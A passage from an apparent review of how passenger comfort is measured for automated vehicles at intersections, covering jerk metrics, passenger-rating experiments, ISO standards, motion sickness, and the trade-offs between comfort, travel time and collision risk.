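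Jerk limits therefore have to match the filter used to calculate jerk. Bench2Drive took its limits from nuPlan, an earlier benchmark that smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and calculates jerk over 1.5 seconds. Bench2Drive uses a window of only 0.35 seconds, which lets more noise through.

Its code also computes jerk as if the simulator logged 10 readings per second, when it logs 20. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues write that this doubles the jerk, but they may have the direction wrong, because dividing by a time step twice as long as the real one would halve it. Either way, squared jerk is off by a factor of four.

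Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the window, the sampling rate and several errors in the handling of rotation. For the same driving, the comfort score of one system, Orion, rose from 14.8 to 70.2, and it moved from seventh to second among the eight systems. Because they made the corrections together, the result does not show how much of the change came from the filter.

### Steady braking and turns

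Jerk is zero while acceleration is constant, so holding a constant deceleration adds nothing to the squared-jerk score, however hard or long the braking. If a car steadily increases its deceleration to 3 m/s² over one second, holds it for three seconds and steadily reduces it to zero over one second, it slows by 12 m/s and the integral of squared jerk is 18 m²/s⁵. Without the three-second hold, the car slows by only 3 m/s, but the integral, peak jerk and total absolute jerk are the same.

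Acceleration has to be measured separately to tell these two cases apart. The integral of squared acceleration is 33 m²/s³ for the long braking and 6 m²/s³ for the short one. Zainudin and colleagues limit acceleration to 2 m/s² in addition to limiting jerk. Both cars would exceed that acceleration limit, but the car with the long braking would do so for much longer.

Tests in which all vehicles go straight, such as that of Wu and colleagues, also leave out the sideways forces of turning. Zhang and colleagues simulate turns but count only jerk along the path, arguing that the sideways force cannot change a vehicle's speed. Their discomfort measure therefore omits the sideways push on passengers. The length of their right-turn path matches a quarter circle with a radius of 7.5 m, which vehicles enter at 6 m/s. Sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by radius, so at that speed it is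 4.8 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity.

Two ways of calculating jerk in a turn can give different results. Rothenhäusler et al. (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, calculate forward and sideways acceleration relative to the car and then take the change in each from one step to the next. Naidja and colleagues calculate the change in the acceleration vector relative to the road. This vector rotates as the car turns, so it changes even when its size stays the same.

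A car driving round the 7.5 m-radius curve at a steady 6 m/s has zero jerk under the definition of Rothenhäusler et al. and 3.8 m/s³ under that of Naidja et al., more than four times the comfort limit Naidja et al. use. Zero better describes the change passengers feel, because they turn with the car and the push on them is constant.

Leaving out turns can also hide differences between controllers. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* reports sideways jerk separately for straight roads and turns. On straight roads, its controller had a sideways jerk of 0.052 m/s³, compared with 0.084 m/s³ for an earlier controller trained by imitation, a ratio of 1.6. In turns, the figures were 0.065 and 0.242 m/s³, a ratio of 3.7.

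## Whether jerk tracks what passengers feel

Wu et al. and Zhang et al. both use squared jerk as a stand-in for discomfort, but their vehicles are simulated, so no passengers could confirm that it works. Whether jerk tracks discomfort depends partly on the kind of discomfort. Passengers may dislike a sudden jolt, feel sick after half an hour of stopping and starting, or be frightened when another car passes close by. Most experiments in which passengers rate their ride are about jolts.

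### The Delft experiment

To separate the effects of acceleration and jerk, de Winkel and colleagues had 23 students and staff of Delft University of Technology sit in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. The platform gave each person 136 short pulses of motion forwards, backwards, left or right, in random order. In each pulse, acceleration rose to a peak, fell through zero to an equal peak in the opposite direction and returned to zero. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. Sixty pulses followed a sine wave and the other 76 a triangular wave, in which acceleration changes at a constant rate between its peaks.

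Participants first felt three training pulses with average properties and learned to rate that level of discomfort as 100. They then rated a pulse that felt twice as uncomfortable as 200, and one that felt half as uncomfortable as 50. Afterwards, each participant wrote down which number on their own scale matched each of seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers used these answers to convert everyone's ratings to a common scale from 1 (excellent) to 7 (terrible).

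Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 participants. In the model fitted to everyone's ratings, an extra 1 m/s² of peak acceleration adds about 2.3 points of discomfort for forward sine pulses and 3.0 for sideways ones, while an extra 1 m/s³ of peak jerk lowers discomfort by about 0.05 points. Raising peak jerk from 8 to 15 m/s³ therefore lowers discomfort by less than 0.4 points, about as much as reducing peak acceleration by 0.16 m/s². Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants, increased it for six and had no clear effect on the other five.

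From the same ratings, de Winkel and colleagues estimated the highest peak acceleration that would receive each label, for sine pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³. Backward pulses most resemble braking.

| Label | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 m/s² | 0.18 m/s² | 0.03 m/s² |
| Very good | 0.56 m/s² | 0.46 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² |
| Good | 0.89 m/s² | 0.79 m/s² | 0.64 m/s² |
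| So-so | 1.23 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Bad | 1.89 m/s² | 1.79 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Very bad | 2.12 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

Anything above the last row counts as terrible. The forward and backward limits in that row are extrapolations, because the strongest pulse in the experiment was 2 m/s². The limits are also strict compared with ordinary traffic. In the team's recordings of urban driving in The Hague, the 99th percentile of acceleration was 2.2 m/s², which counts as terrible in every direction.

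### Why pulses with higher jerk felt better

A sine pulse with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J lasts 2πA/J seconds, so raising the jerk at a fixed peak acceleration shortens the pulse. With a peak of 1.1 m/s², raising the jerk from 8 to 15 m/s³ cuts the duration from 0.86 to 0.46 seconds and the distance the seat moves from 13 to 4 cm. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of higher jerk from that of a smaller movement. Afterwards, some participants said that the sharpest pulses were too brief to bother them, while others said that a stronger kick was worse.

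A car approaching an intersection cannot shorten its braking much by using higher jerk, because it has to lose a certain amount of speed. Slowing by 10 m/s with a peak deceleration of 2 m/s² takes 10/2 + 2/J seconds if the braking builds up and fades at the same jerk J. That is 7 seconds with a jerk of 1 m/s³ and 5.2 seconds with 10 m/s³. The tenfold increase in jerk shortens the braking by about a quarter, whereas it would cut a pulse in the simulator to a tenth of its length. The result from Delft is therefore a poor reason to let a car brake abruptly.

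Squared jerk can rise even when passengers feel more comfortable, which is a problem for using it to measure discomfort. For peak acceleration A and peak jerk J, the integral of squared jerk is π·A·J for a sine pulse and 4·A·J for a triangular one. Doubling either peak while holding the other constant therefore doubles the integral. Passengers did feel worse when peak acceleration doubled, but on average they felt slightly better when peak jerk doubled. Triangular pulses are 36% shorter than sine pulses with the same peak acceleration and peak jerk and have 27% more squared jerk, yet 20 of the 23 participants found them more comfortable.

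The range of motions tested limits how far these findings apply. The platform could move only about half a metre from its centre, so it could not produce long, gentle pulses, including all those planned with a jerk of 0.5 m/s³. Careful braking at an intersection produces this kind of motion. The experiment also did not test sudden steps in acceleration like those possible in Wu and colleagues' simulator. De Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that jerks above 15 m/s³ would increase discomfort.

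The participants, whose average age was 29, also kept their eyes closed and felt one isolated pulse at a time. Several said that not knowing what was coming was itself uncomfortable. A passenger who can see a red light or a queue ahead may mind the same braking less.

### Where the limit of 2.94 m/s³ comes from

A much older review, Hoberock's *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (1976), suggests that jerk does matter. It covers eleven studies of how passengers respond to speeding up and slowing down. Six asked passengers for their opinion, and five measured something related to comfort, such as loss of balance. Hoberock judged that a jerk above 0.30 g per second (2.94 m/s³) was unlikely to be acceptable in most public transport, but cautioned that the studies differed too much to support a firm conclusion about any particular combination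 of acceleration and jerk. The limit is Hoberock's judgment from mixed evidence, and no experiment measured it as a threshold.

Public transport also has standing passengers, whose main problem is staying upright. In the 1930s, an engineer named Hirshfeld had 110 people aged 11 to 78 stand on a small car that accelerated from rest. People who faced forward without support kept their balance better when jerk was higher. When acceleration reached 1.5 m/s², they stayed balanced in 42% of tests at the lowest of the three jerk levels that Hoberock tabulates and in 70% at the highest. Hirshfeld suggested that a firm start prompts people to brace themselves, while a gentle one leaves them unprepared later.

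This advantage seemed to end at a jerk of about 2.1 m/s³. When acceleration built up at 3 m/s³ or more, nobody kept their balance at 1.1 m/s². Sharper motion may also be harmless to seated passengers up to a point, but the experiment does not show where that point would be for someone belted into a car seat.

In a 2000 study on Swedish trains by Johan Förstberg, summarised by de Winkel and colleagues, 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³. Filtering the data differently changed these limits to 0.52 m/s² and 1.18 m/s³, nearly tripling the jerk limit. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the first pair as the level at which discomfort begins in automated vehicles.

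Hoberock also doubted that opinions given after a short test ride show what people will accept every day. Drivers regularly brake harder than the 0.11 to 0.15 g (1.1 to 1.5 m/s²) that most of the surveyed studies found acceptable. In one of those studies, a hidden instrument in a University of Michigan car recorded 8,934 uses of the brakes, 35% of which exceeded 0.15 g. However, drivers can choose when to brake and prepare for it, unlike passengers.

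### Ratings from cars and a driving simulator

*Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on a test track at Chang'an University in China. A trained driver took 36 people through nine accelerations, nine stops from 60 km/h and 18 turns. The passengers pressed a button after each manoeuvre to record how they felt, which gave 1,296 ratings. Higher acceleration made discomfort more likely in all three kinds of manoeuvre. When the car was speeding up, jerk was also associated with discomfort when analysed alone, but the association was no longer statistically significant in a regression that included acceleration.

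Wang and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether a passenger would report discomfort. It was right 69% of the time with only jerk data, 75% with only acceleration data and 79% with both. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so jerk contains information about discomfort. Acceleration seems to already provide most of that information, since adding jerk raised accuracy by only four percentage points. That is about eight of the 207 ratings in the test set, which could be chance. Adding the passengers' sex and susceptibility to motion sickness raised accuracy to 84%.

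*User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Hanna Bellem and colleagues in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did. In the paper's own experiment, an automated Volkswagen Golf braked in three ways on a German test track. The One-Step profile was typical of driver assistance systems. The other two copied a professional chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator, let the car roll for about two seconds and then braked. The table adds the integral of squared jerk over the period when braking builds up, calculated from the planned motion.

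| Profile | Peak deceleration | Jerk during build-up | Integral of squared jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | 1.0 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ | 0.60 m²/s⁵ |
| Two-Step V1 | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.3 m/s³ | 0.65 m²/s⁵ |
| Two-Step V2 | 1.5 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.6 m/s³ | 1.10 m²/s⁵ |

The 36 participants rode through two curves, past a speed limit sign and up to a stop sign, and rated each braking from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable). Average ratings exceeded 6 for every profile in every scenario, and the differences between profiles were not quite significant (p = 0.053). Ratings this close to the top of the scale left little room for a difference to appear. The jerks were also small. Horn and colleagues cite an average of 0.53 m/s³ as the smallest difference in jerk that people notice, and the second steps of the two chauffeur profiles differ by only 0.3 m/s³.

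Rankings separated the profiles better. Participants ranked Two-Step V1 first significantly more often than Two-Step V2, and in interviews they called V2 "sporty" and "jerky" more often than the other profiles. V2 has the worst squared jerk too. But it also brakes hardest, so these results don't show whether passengers minded its jerk or its deceleration. V1 and One-Step have nearly the same squared jerk, and their rankings did not differ significantly.

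All these ratings are much more favourable than those from Delft, where a backward pulse of 1.5 m/s² would count as bad. On the test track, participants felt a planned stop in a real car, and those who were not playing a phone game could see it coming. The threshold for uncomfortable braking thus depends heavily on the test.

In a study in the University of Leeds driving simulator, higher jerk was associated with more comfort. Peng, Wei and colleagues, in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, had 24 people ride along a simulated British road about six miles long with three automated driving styles. Two styles were recordings of a cautious and an aggressive human driver, and the third was a controller trained on human driving. Participants rated their comfort from −5 to +5 on each of 24 sections of the road. The researchers compared these ratings with the largest value of each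 motion variable in the section.

Comfort was 0.34 points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in peak forward jerk, and 0.93 points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in sideways acceleration. Forward acceleration had no significant effect, perhaps because the road had many bends, no other traffic and no sudden braking. Like de Winkel and colleagues, Peng and colleagues suggest that passengers may tolerate high jerk when it is brief.

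The analysis doesn't show that jerk in general has no effect on comfort, though. It left out sideways jerk because this was so strongly correlated (0.92) with yaw acceleration, the rate at which the car's turning speeds up or slows down. Yaw acceleration was associated with lower comfort, but sideways jerk could equally be the cause, which matters for turns at intersections.

Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, tested stronger braking in situations closer to those an intersection controller handles. In their study, 41 people rode in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² for crosswalks and blind intersections. Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates.

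Squared jerk can reverse that preference and rank harder braking as more comfortable. While braking builds up at a constant jerk, the integral of squared jerk is the peak deceleration times the jerk. A car that reaches 3.5 m/s² at 1 m/s³ therefore scores 3.5, while one that reaches 1.5 m/s² at 4 m/s³ scores 6.0. As a measure of jolts, squared jerk is most useful for comparing controllers with similar peak accelerations.

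Even a good measure of the car's motion cannot fully capture discomfort, because people in the same car react differently. Xu and colleagues drove 60 people aged 21 to 28 around a test track, with a phone strapped to each passenger's back to record their body movement. They compared pairs of passengers who were of the same sex, were equally prone to motion sickness and had felt the same manoeuvre, but disagreed about whether it was uncomfortable. During ordinary acceleration, the upper bodies of those who reported discomfort rocked forwards or backwards at a 67% higher peak speed than those of passengers who did not.

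Xu and colleagues did not test jerk as a predictor. They conclude that posture causes the discomfort, but discomfort may also change how passengers hold themselves. In either case, any score calculated from the vehicle's motion is the same for two passengers on the same ride, even if their posture and discomfort differ.

### What the ISO standards rest on

Papers often cite International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for comfort limits. ISO 22179 covers cruise control systems that keep their distance from the car in front and can brake to a stop. Depending on speed, its limits are 2 to 4 m/s² for acceleration, 3.5 to 5 m/s² for braking and 2.5 to 5 m/s³ for negative jerk. De Winkel and colleagues point out that the standard gives no empirical grounds for these values. The standard also applies to drivers who supervise the system, not to passengers who may be reading.

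ISO 2631, a standard for evaluating vibration and shock, notes that the same vibration may be unacceptable in one situation and enjoyable in another. Its vibration method gives some frequencies more weight than others and takes the root mean square of acceleration. When de Winkel and colleagues applied it to their pulses, it explained 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, compared with 75% for their own model based on peak acceleration, jerk, direction and shape. The method predicts that discomfort increases with frequency over the range they tested, but participants' ratings showed that it decreased.

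The shock method in the same standard did better, at 61%. It estimates how the spine responds to a push, raises each acceleration peak to the sixth power, adds the results and takes the sixth root. One peak therefore counts as much as 64 peaks half its height. The method is meant to predict harm to health, and it probably worked here because its result closely follows peak acceleration (a correlation of 0.93).

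Neither method sets a limit on jerk. The limits researchers use range from 0.42 m/s³ in the Swedish train study to 5 m/s³ in ISO 22179. Staying below one of these limits is weak evidence that a controller is comfortable unless the limit comes from similar passengers and similar motion.

### Motion sickness

Motion sickness builds up under slow, repeated motion. Diels, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Motion sickness in automated vehicles*, cite an estimate that two thirds of car passengers suffer from it. In cars, the main causes are accelerating, braking and cornering. Automation may make motion sickness more common by turning drivers into passengers who read or watch a screen.

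ISO 2631-1 estimates the percentage of people who will vomit as

⅓ × a × √t,

where t is the exposure in seconds and a is the average acceleration in m/s², weighted so that motion at about 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds, counts most. Above 1 Hz, motion causes almost no vomiting. A weighted acceleration of 0.5 m/s² for 30 minutes gives 7%.

The formula comes from research on vertical motion in ships, and Diels and colleagues stress that nobody has validated it for the horizontal motion of cars. Laboratory experiments suggest horizontal motion causes more sickness, and one proposed correction multiplies the result by √2, which would raise the 7% to 10%. Vomiting is also an extreme outcome, and the milder symptoms more relevant to ordinary car rides may depend on motion differently.

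Squared jerk gives most weight to fast motion, which hardly causes sickness. If acceleration follows a sine wave with peak A and frequency f, the mean squared jerk is (2πfA)²/2. For a peak of 1 m/s², it is 0.8 m²/s⁶ at 0.2 Hz and 19.7 m²/s⁶ at 1 Hz. The faster motion's value is 25 times higher, although the slower motion is more likely to make people sick. A controller can therefore lower its squared jerk but make passengers sicker by replacing quick corrections with slow surges.

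The test is also too short to estimate sickness. A car in Wu and colleagues' simulator crosses in about 12 seconds, while the ISO formula is meant for exposures of 20 minutes to six hours. An estimate would require simulating a whole journey through many intersections and calculating a weighted dose from its accelerations.

### Feeling safe near other vehicles

Passengers also count feeling safe as part of comfort. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, interviewed 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute minibus ride through Delft. The passengers believed the vehicle was driving itself, but a hidden driver controlled it. The study separates physical comfort, which includes the forces on the body, from psychological comfort, which includes trust and a feeling of safety. Some passengers felt at ease even though the ride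 was physically uncomfortable. The interviews suggest that passengers want smooth, cautious driving and early reactions to unexpected events.

The reason for braking can also change how people judge it. In the experiment by Carlowitz and colleagues, passengers accepted braking at 3.5 m/s² more readily when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. At the blind intersections, how hard the car braked affected their ratings more than whether another vehicle was approaching. Squared jerk doesn't depend on the reason for braking, so an emergency stop for a pedestrian gets the same score as an equally sharp stop for no reason.

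At an intersection without traffic lights, the most frightening crossing may be one with no jerk. A reservation scheme can send two cars through the same spot half a second apart, both at constant speed. Their squared jerk is zero, while a car that slows down to leave a larger gap gets a higher discomfort score. Barbier and colleagues treated gaps under four seconds as alarming to passengers, which would rule out many of the crossings that make such schemes efficient. Passengers may get used to smaller gaps when they know the cars are coordinated, but none of these rating studies tested that. Until one does, post-encroachment time can at least show how close in time passengers come to other cars.

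## How safety, speed and comfort pull against one another

A car that leaves a larger gap reaches the conflict zone later, which lengthens its trip, and the change in speed this requires makes the ride less comfortable. For a given gap, the delay is the same however the car slows down, but the discomfort depends heavily on how early it starts slowing.

### The least jerk for a given change of speed

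Suppose a car has to change its speed by Δv in D seconds, with zero acceleration at the start and at the end. The area under its acceleration curve must then equal Δv. Among all the curves that meet these conditions, the one with the least squared jerk is a parabola:

a(t) = 6Δv · t(D − t) / D³.

Any change h(t) added to the parabola must be zero at both ends and have zero total area, or the conditions would no longer hold. The parabola's jerk changes at a constant rate, so the integral of its jerk times the jerk of h is proportional to the area of h, which is zero. The integral of squared jerk therefore increases by the integral of h's own squared jerk, which is positive, so every departure from the parabola makes the ride less comfortable.

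The parabola's jerk is 6Δv(D − 2t)/D³, and the integral of its square is

12Δv² / D³.

Halving the time available therefore raises the cost eightfold. The hardest acceleration comes halfway through and is 1.5Δv/D.

If a car at 10 m/s must reach the conflict zone one second later than planned, at its original speed, it can slow by Δv over D seconds and recover over another D seconds. Its average speed over these 2D seconds is Δv/2 below normal, so it falls Δv·D metres behind. One second at 10 m/s is 10 m, so Δv = 10/D. The total discomfort from the two speed changes is 2 × 12 × (10/D)²/D³ = 2400/D⁵.

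| | D = 2.5 s | D = 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the conflict zone when slowing begins | 40 m | 90 m |
| Lowest speed | 6 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Hardest braking | 2.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Highest jerk | 3.8 m/s³ | 0.5 m/s³ |
| Integral of squared jerk | 24.6 m²/s⁵ | 0.77 m²/s⁵ |
| Delay | 1 s | 1 s |

Both cars average 9.4 m/s over a 150 m road, but the first car's discomfort is 32 times the second's. If a car could spread its one-second delay over the whole 150 m, D would be 8 seconds and its discomfort would be 0.07.

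The figure of 2400/D⁵ is slightly above the minimum because the calculation uses a separate parabola for each half of the manoeuvre. Applying Zhang and colleagues' minimum-jerk solution for the conflict zone to the whole manoeuvre gives 2250/D⁵, which is 6% less. With this solution, the car slows by a little less and stays near its lowest speed for longer.

The hardest braking in this manoeuvre is 15/D² m/s², so a car limited to braking at 3 m/s² needs a D of at least 2.2 seconds and must begin about 35 m before the conflict zone. If it starts closer, it must brake more abruptly or enter the zone below its original speed, and a slower car takes longer to clear the zone for the next one.

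### The Pareto front

An operating point is one setting of a controller's caution, together with the resulting collision ratio, average speed and discomfort. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on all three metrics and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of operating points that no other point dominates. On the front, a controller can improve one metric only by making another worse. The car that starts to slow 40 m out is not on the front, because the one that starts 90 m out is just as fast and more comfortable.

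One controller can outperform another without any trade-off. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* reports that one of its two learned controllers was best on safety, efficiency and comfort, with an average jerk of 0.63 m/s³ against 3.25 m/s³ for the other. A gap like this probably reflects how well each controller was trained, and it doesn't show how much speed a controller must give up for comfort.

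Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, looked for a Pareto front in recordings of real automated vehicles, some turning left at intersections in Washington, D.C., and others driving on a motorway. They scored each moment for safety, efficiency and "interaction", which in their study means low jerk and gentle braking. Only 43 moments (0.23%) were on the front, which they see as evidence that vehicles rarely do well on all three scores at once.

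Large sets of points usually have few on their front, however. The percentage implies about 18,700 moments. If each moment had three random, unrelated scores, about 55 would be on the front on average, so 43 is roughly what chance would produce. Traffic also differs from moment to moment, and a moment off the front may have been as good as the traffic allowed. A front is informative about a controller only if all its points come from the same traffic.

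### Travel time, energy and comfort in optimal control

Optimal control can trace a Pareto front exactly by solving the same problem many times with different weights. Zhang and Cassandras (2019) did this for travel time and energy in *Decentralized Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*. Each CAV on the 400 m approach minimises a weighted sum of its travel time and its squared acceleration. Zhang and Cassandras then estimate energy use from speed and acceleration, using a formula fitted to experimental data.

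| | Average travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time weighted more | 28.92 s | 0.047 |
| Equal weights | 30.99 s | 0.045 |
| Energy weighted more | 34.98 s | 0.042 |
| Traffic lights with fixed timing | 44.17 s | 0.052 |

Going from the fastest setting to the slowest adds 21% to travel time and saves 11% of the energy. All three settings have lower travel time and energy use than the traffic lights, so comparing only one of them with the lights would hide this trade-off. Part of the improvement over the lights may come from the vehicles, because those at the lights were not CAVs.

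Comfort also trades off against energy use. In both Zhang and colleagues and Zhang and Cassandras, vehicles inside the 30 m square minimise a weighted sum of squared acceleration and squared jerk. Varying the weight gives a curve along which reducing one term increases the other.

The formulas above show roughly how steep such a curve is. Changing speed by Δv in D seconds requires an integral of squared acceleration of at least Δv²/D, which constant acceleration achieves. The parabolic acceleration profile with the least jerk requires 1.2Δv²/D, only 20% more. Squared jerk grows without limit as that 20% shrinks to zero, because constant acceleration has to start and stop in a jump.

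Neither curve for the square shows how much longer a more comfortable crossing would take, because the crossing time is fixed in advance. The fixed values can matter more than the weights. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a vehicle turning right enters and leaves at 6 m/s and must take 3 seconds to cover 11.8 m, which would take 2 seconds at a steady speed. It therefore has to slow to about 2 m/s and speed up again. If its acceleration is zero at both ends, the integral of squared jerk is at least 115 m²/s⁵.

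A vehicle that entered at 3.9 m/s and kept that speed would also take 3 seconds, with no jerk along its path. It could slow to that speed gradually on the 400 m approach. This solution is not on the curve for the square because the entry speed is fixed.

### Comfort against capacity

Le Vine, Zolfaghari and Polak (2015), in *Autonomous cars*, studied how an intersection performs when automated cars ride as smoothly as trains. They simulated a four-way urban junction where 25% of the cars were driverless and the rest had human drivers. The driverless cars accelerated and braked like light rail trains in some scenarios and like high-speed trains, which are smoother still, in others. Further variants included longer yellow lights and larger following distances. They ran each of the 16 scenarios 100 times, for one simulated hour each time, and compared the average delay and capacity with those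 of all-human traffic.

Congestion was worse than with human drivers in every scenario, according to Greater Auckland's *driverless cars to increase congestion* (2015), a blog post that quotes the news site CityLab's report on the study. Viewpoint Vancouver's *Another Unexpected Consequence of Driverless Cars* (2015) quotes the study's conclusion that the trade-off between capacity and comfort was greater under the limits for high-speed rail than under those for light rail.

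Le Vine compares the effect to waiting behind a heavy truck when the light turns green. A car that accelerates from rest at a constant rate a loses v/(2a) seconds by the time it reaches speed v, compared with a car already travelling at v. For a speed of 14 m/s (50 km/h), the loss is 3.5 seconds at 2 m/s² and 7 seconds at 1 m/s². Cars far enough behind one that accelerates at 1 m/s² therefore reach the stop line up to 3.5 seconds later than if it had accelerated at 2 m/s². If cars otherwise cross the line every 2 seconds, nearly two fewer get through on that green light. A minority of gentle cars can affect most queues, because when one car in four is automated, 68% of four-car queues contain at least one.

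The study's simulation had no pedestrians, who would add stops and delay. But Le Vine acknowledged that congestion might clear up once all cars are driverless, or once there are enough of them to form platoons.

The result also depends on treating comfort as a limit on acceleration. A reader who commented on the Greater Auckland post objected that passengers mind sudden changes in acceleration more than acceleration itself, so a driverless car could accelerate harder than a train if it did so smoothly. If acceleration builds up to a peak of a and fades at a jerk of J, the time lost in reaching speed v is v/(2a) + a/(2J). With a peak acceleration of 2 m/s² and a jerk of 1 m/s³, a car loses 4.5 seconds on the way to 14 m/s, which is 2.5 seconds less than a car that accelerates at a constant 1 m/s². Limiting jerk therefore adds much less delay than limiting acceleration, but the Delft experiment,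 in which acceleration affected discomfort far more than jerk did, suggests that it also improves comfort less.

The effect of a comfort limit on travel time also depends on how strict the limit is. *Platooning of autonomous public transport vehicles* simulates an automated urban transit system. A sideways acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s², meant for standing bus passengers, had no significant effect on travel time, but the stricter limits for light rail and high-speed trains caused delay.

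*Capacity Analysis of Intersections* (2022) calculates the capacity of an intersection where CAVs don't keep to lanes and can use its whole surface. Raising their maximum acceleration from 2 to 4 m/s² increased capacity by 17% to 28%, but most of the passengers whose ratings the previous section described would dislike 4 m/s².

### Comfort against safety

Smooth control also makes a car slower to respond to danger. In *Efficient Intersection Control for Minimally Guided Vehicles* (2017), simulated vehicles whose acceleration could change instantly had no collisions. When their acceleration followed a smooth sine curve, the chance of a collision was 0.01% with the same safety margins of 9 m and 0.2 seconds. Larger margins would compensate, but they reduce the capacity of the intersection and so can slow traffic.

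Stopping distance explains the effect. If braking builds up to b and fades again at a jerk of J, a car with speed v stops within

(v/2) × (v/b + b/J).

A car braking from 10 m/s at up to 3 m/s² needs 18 m to stop at a jerk of 10 m/s³ and 32 m at 1 m/s³. If an obstacle is 25 m away when braking starts, the first car stops in time and the second hits it.

A controller can avoid most of this conflict by limiting jerk only in planned manoeuvres and braking fully in an emergency. The hard stop in the example adds 60 m²/s⁵ of squared jerk. If one vehicle in 1,000 needs such a stop, the average rises by 0.06 m²/s⁵, so the comfort score hardly changes. This requires the controller to recognise an emergency in time.

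Limited sight creates a similar conflict. A car that can see only 15 m of the crossing road has to approach slowly enough to stop within that distance. If we ignore reaction time and jerk, its speed can be at most √(2 × b × 15), where b is its braking rate. That is 6.7 m/s for braking of 1.5 m/s², 8.7 m/s for 2.5 m/s² and 10.2 m/s for 3.5 m/s². Carlowitz and colleagues tested these three rates, and passengers generally preferred the lower two. A car that approaches at 10 m/s with this view risks either a collision or a stop that its passengers would dislike.

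### From reckless to frozen

The more cautious a controller is, the fewer crashes it has and the longer it waits. Suppose a car on a side road must cross one lane of traffic. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 3.5 seconds to travel the 12 m required to clear the lane. It enters only if it judges the gap before the next car to be at least g seconds long. Its estimate of the gap has a random error with a standard deviation of one second, and the other drivers never brake.

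If the other cars arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the mean wait for a gap of at least g seconds is (e^(λg) − 1)/λ − g seconds.

| Smallest gap accepted | Chance that a gap judged to be exactly this long is too short | Mean wait at 900 vehicles per hour | Mean wait at 1,800 vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 31% | 2.9 s | 8.8 s |
| 6 s | 0.6% | 7.9 s | 32 s |
| 8 s | 0.0003% | 17.6 s | 99 s |
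| 10 s | Almost zero | 34.7 s | 285 s |

As mean wait increases, crash risk falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In the lighter traffic, raising the smallest accepted gap from 4 to 6 seconds adds 5 seconds of waiting and makes a borderline gap 50 times less dangerous. Raising it from 8 to 10 seconds adds another 17 seconds and removes a risk of about three in a million. Large perception errors are probably more common in reality than this model assumes, which would make the risk fall more slowly, but the wait would still grow exponentially. At the extreme, a car that accepts no gap at all has a collision ratio of zero but never crosses.

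Gentler acceleration improves comfort but worsens the trade-off between safety and speed. A car that accelerates at 1 m/s² takes 4.9 seconds to clear the lane, so it needs gaps 1.4 seconds longer to keep the same margin. At 900 vehicles per hour, raising the gap threshold from 6 to 7.4 seconds increases the mean wait from 7.9 to 14 seconds.

Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, describe the acceptable part of the trade-off curve between safety and speed as an interval. A vehicle must be aggressive enough to pass within a maximum time and cautious enough to stay below a maximum crash rate. They judge the time against that of a simulated human driver who meets the same pedestrian. The interval is empty if even the most aggressive setting that meets the crash limit is too slow. In that case, the controller needs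 better perception or planning, because adjusting its caution can't satisfy both limits.

Other road users can slow a cautious vehicle further by taking advantage of it. If a vehicle always stops for pedestrians, they learn that they can step out in front of it at any time, and it may hardly move. This is known as the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a remedy from game theory. Their vehicle becomes more likely to slow down as it and a pedestrian approach the same point, but there is always some chance that it won't, which gives the pedestrian a reason to yield.

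Twenty-seven people each crossed the path of a real vehicle 20 times. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%. The pedestrians behaved as though a collision were only as bad as three seconds of delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding uncomfortable closeness to the vehicle as well as a collision.

For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s and a person on board could stop it at any time. There were three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose. The experiment did not compare the vehicle with one that always yields. It shows that people will sometimes give way to a vehicle that doesn't always stop, but not how much time this would save on a street or how risky it would be.

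Two cautious vehicles can also block each other. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), one version of the controller predicts that the other vehicle will take a contested gap, and so gives way. When both vehicles used this version, both gave way, which added 0.21 stalls per run. The vehicles also touched fewer obstacles, but the paper does not count this as a safety benefit, because a stopped vehicle cannot hit an obstacle.

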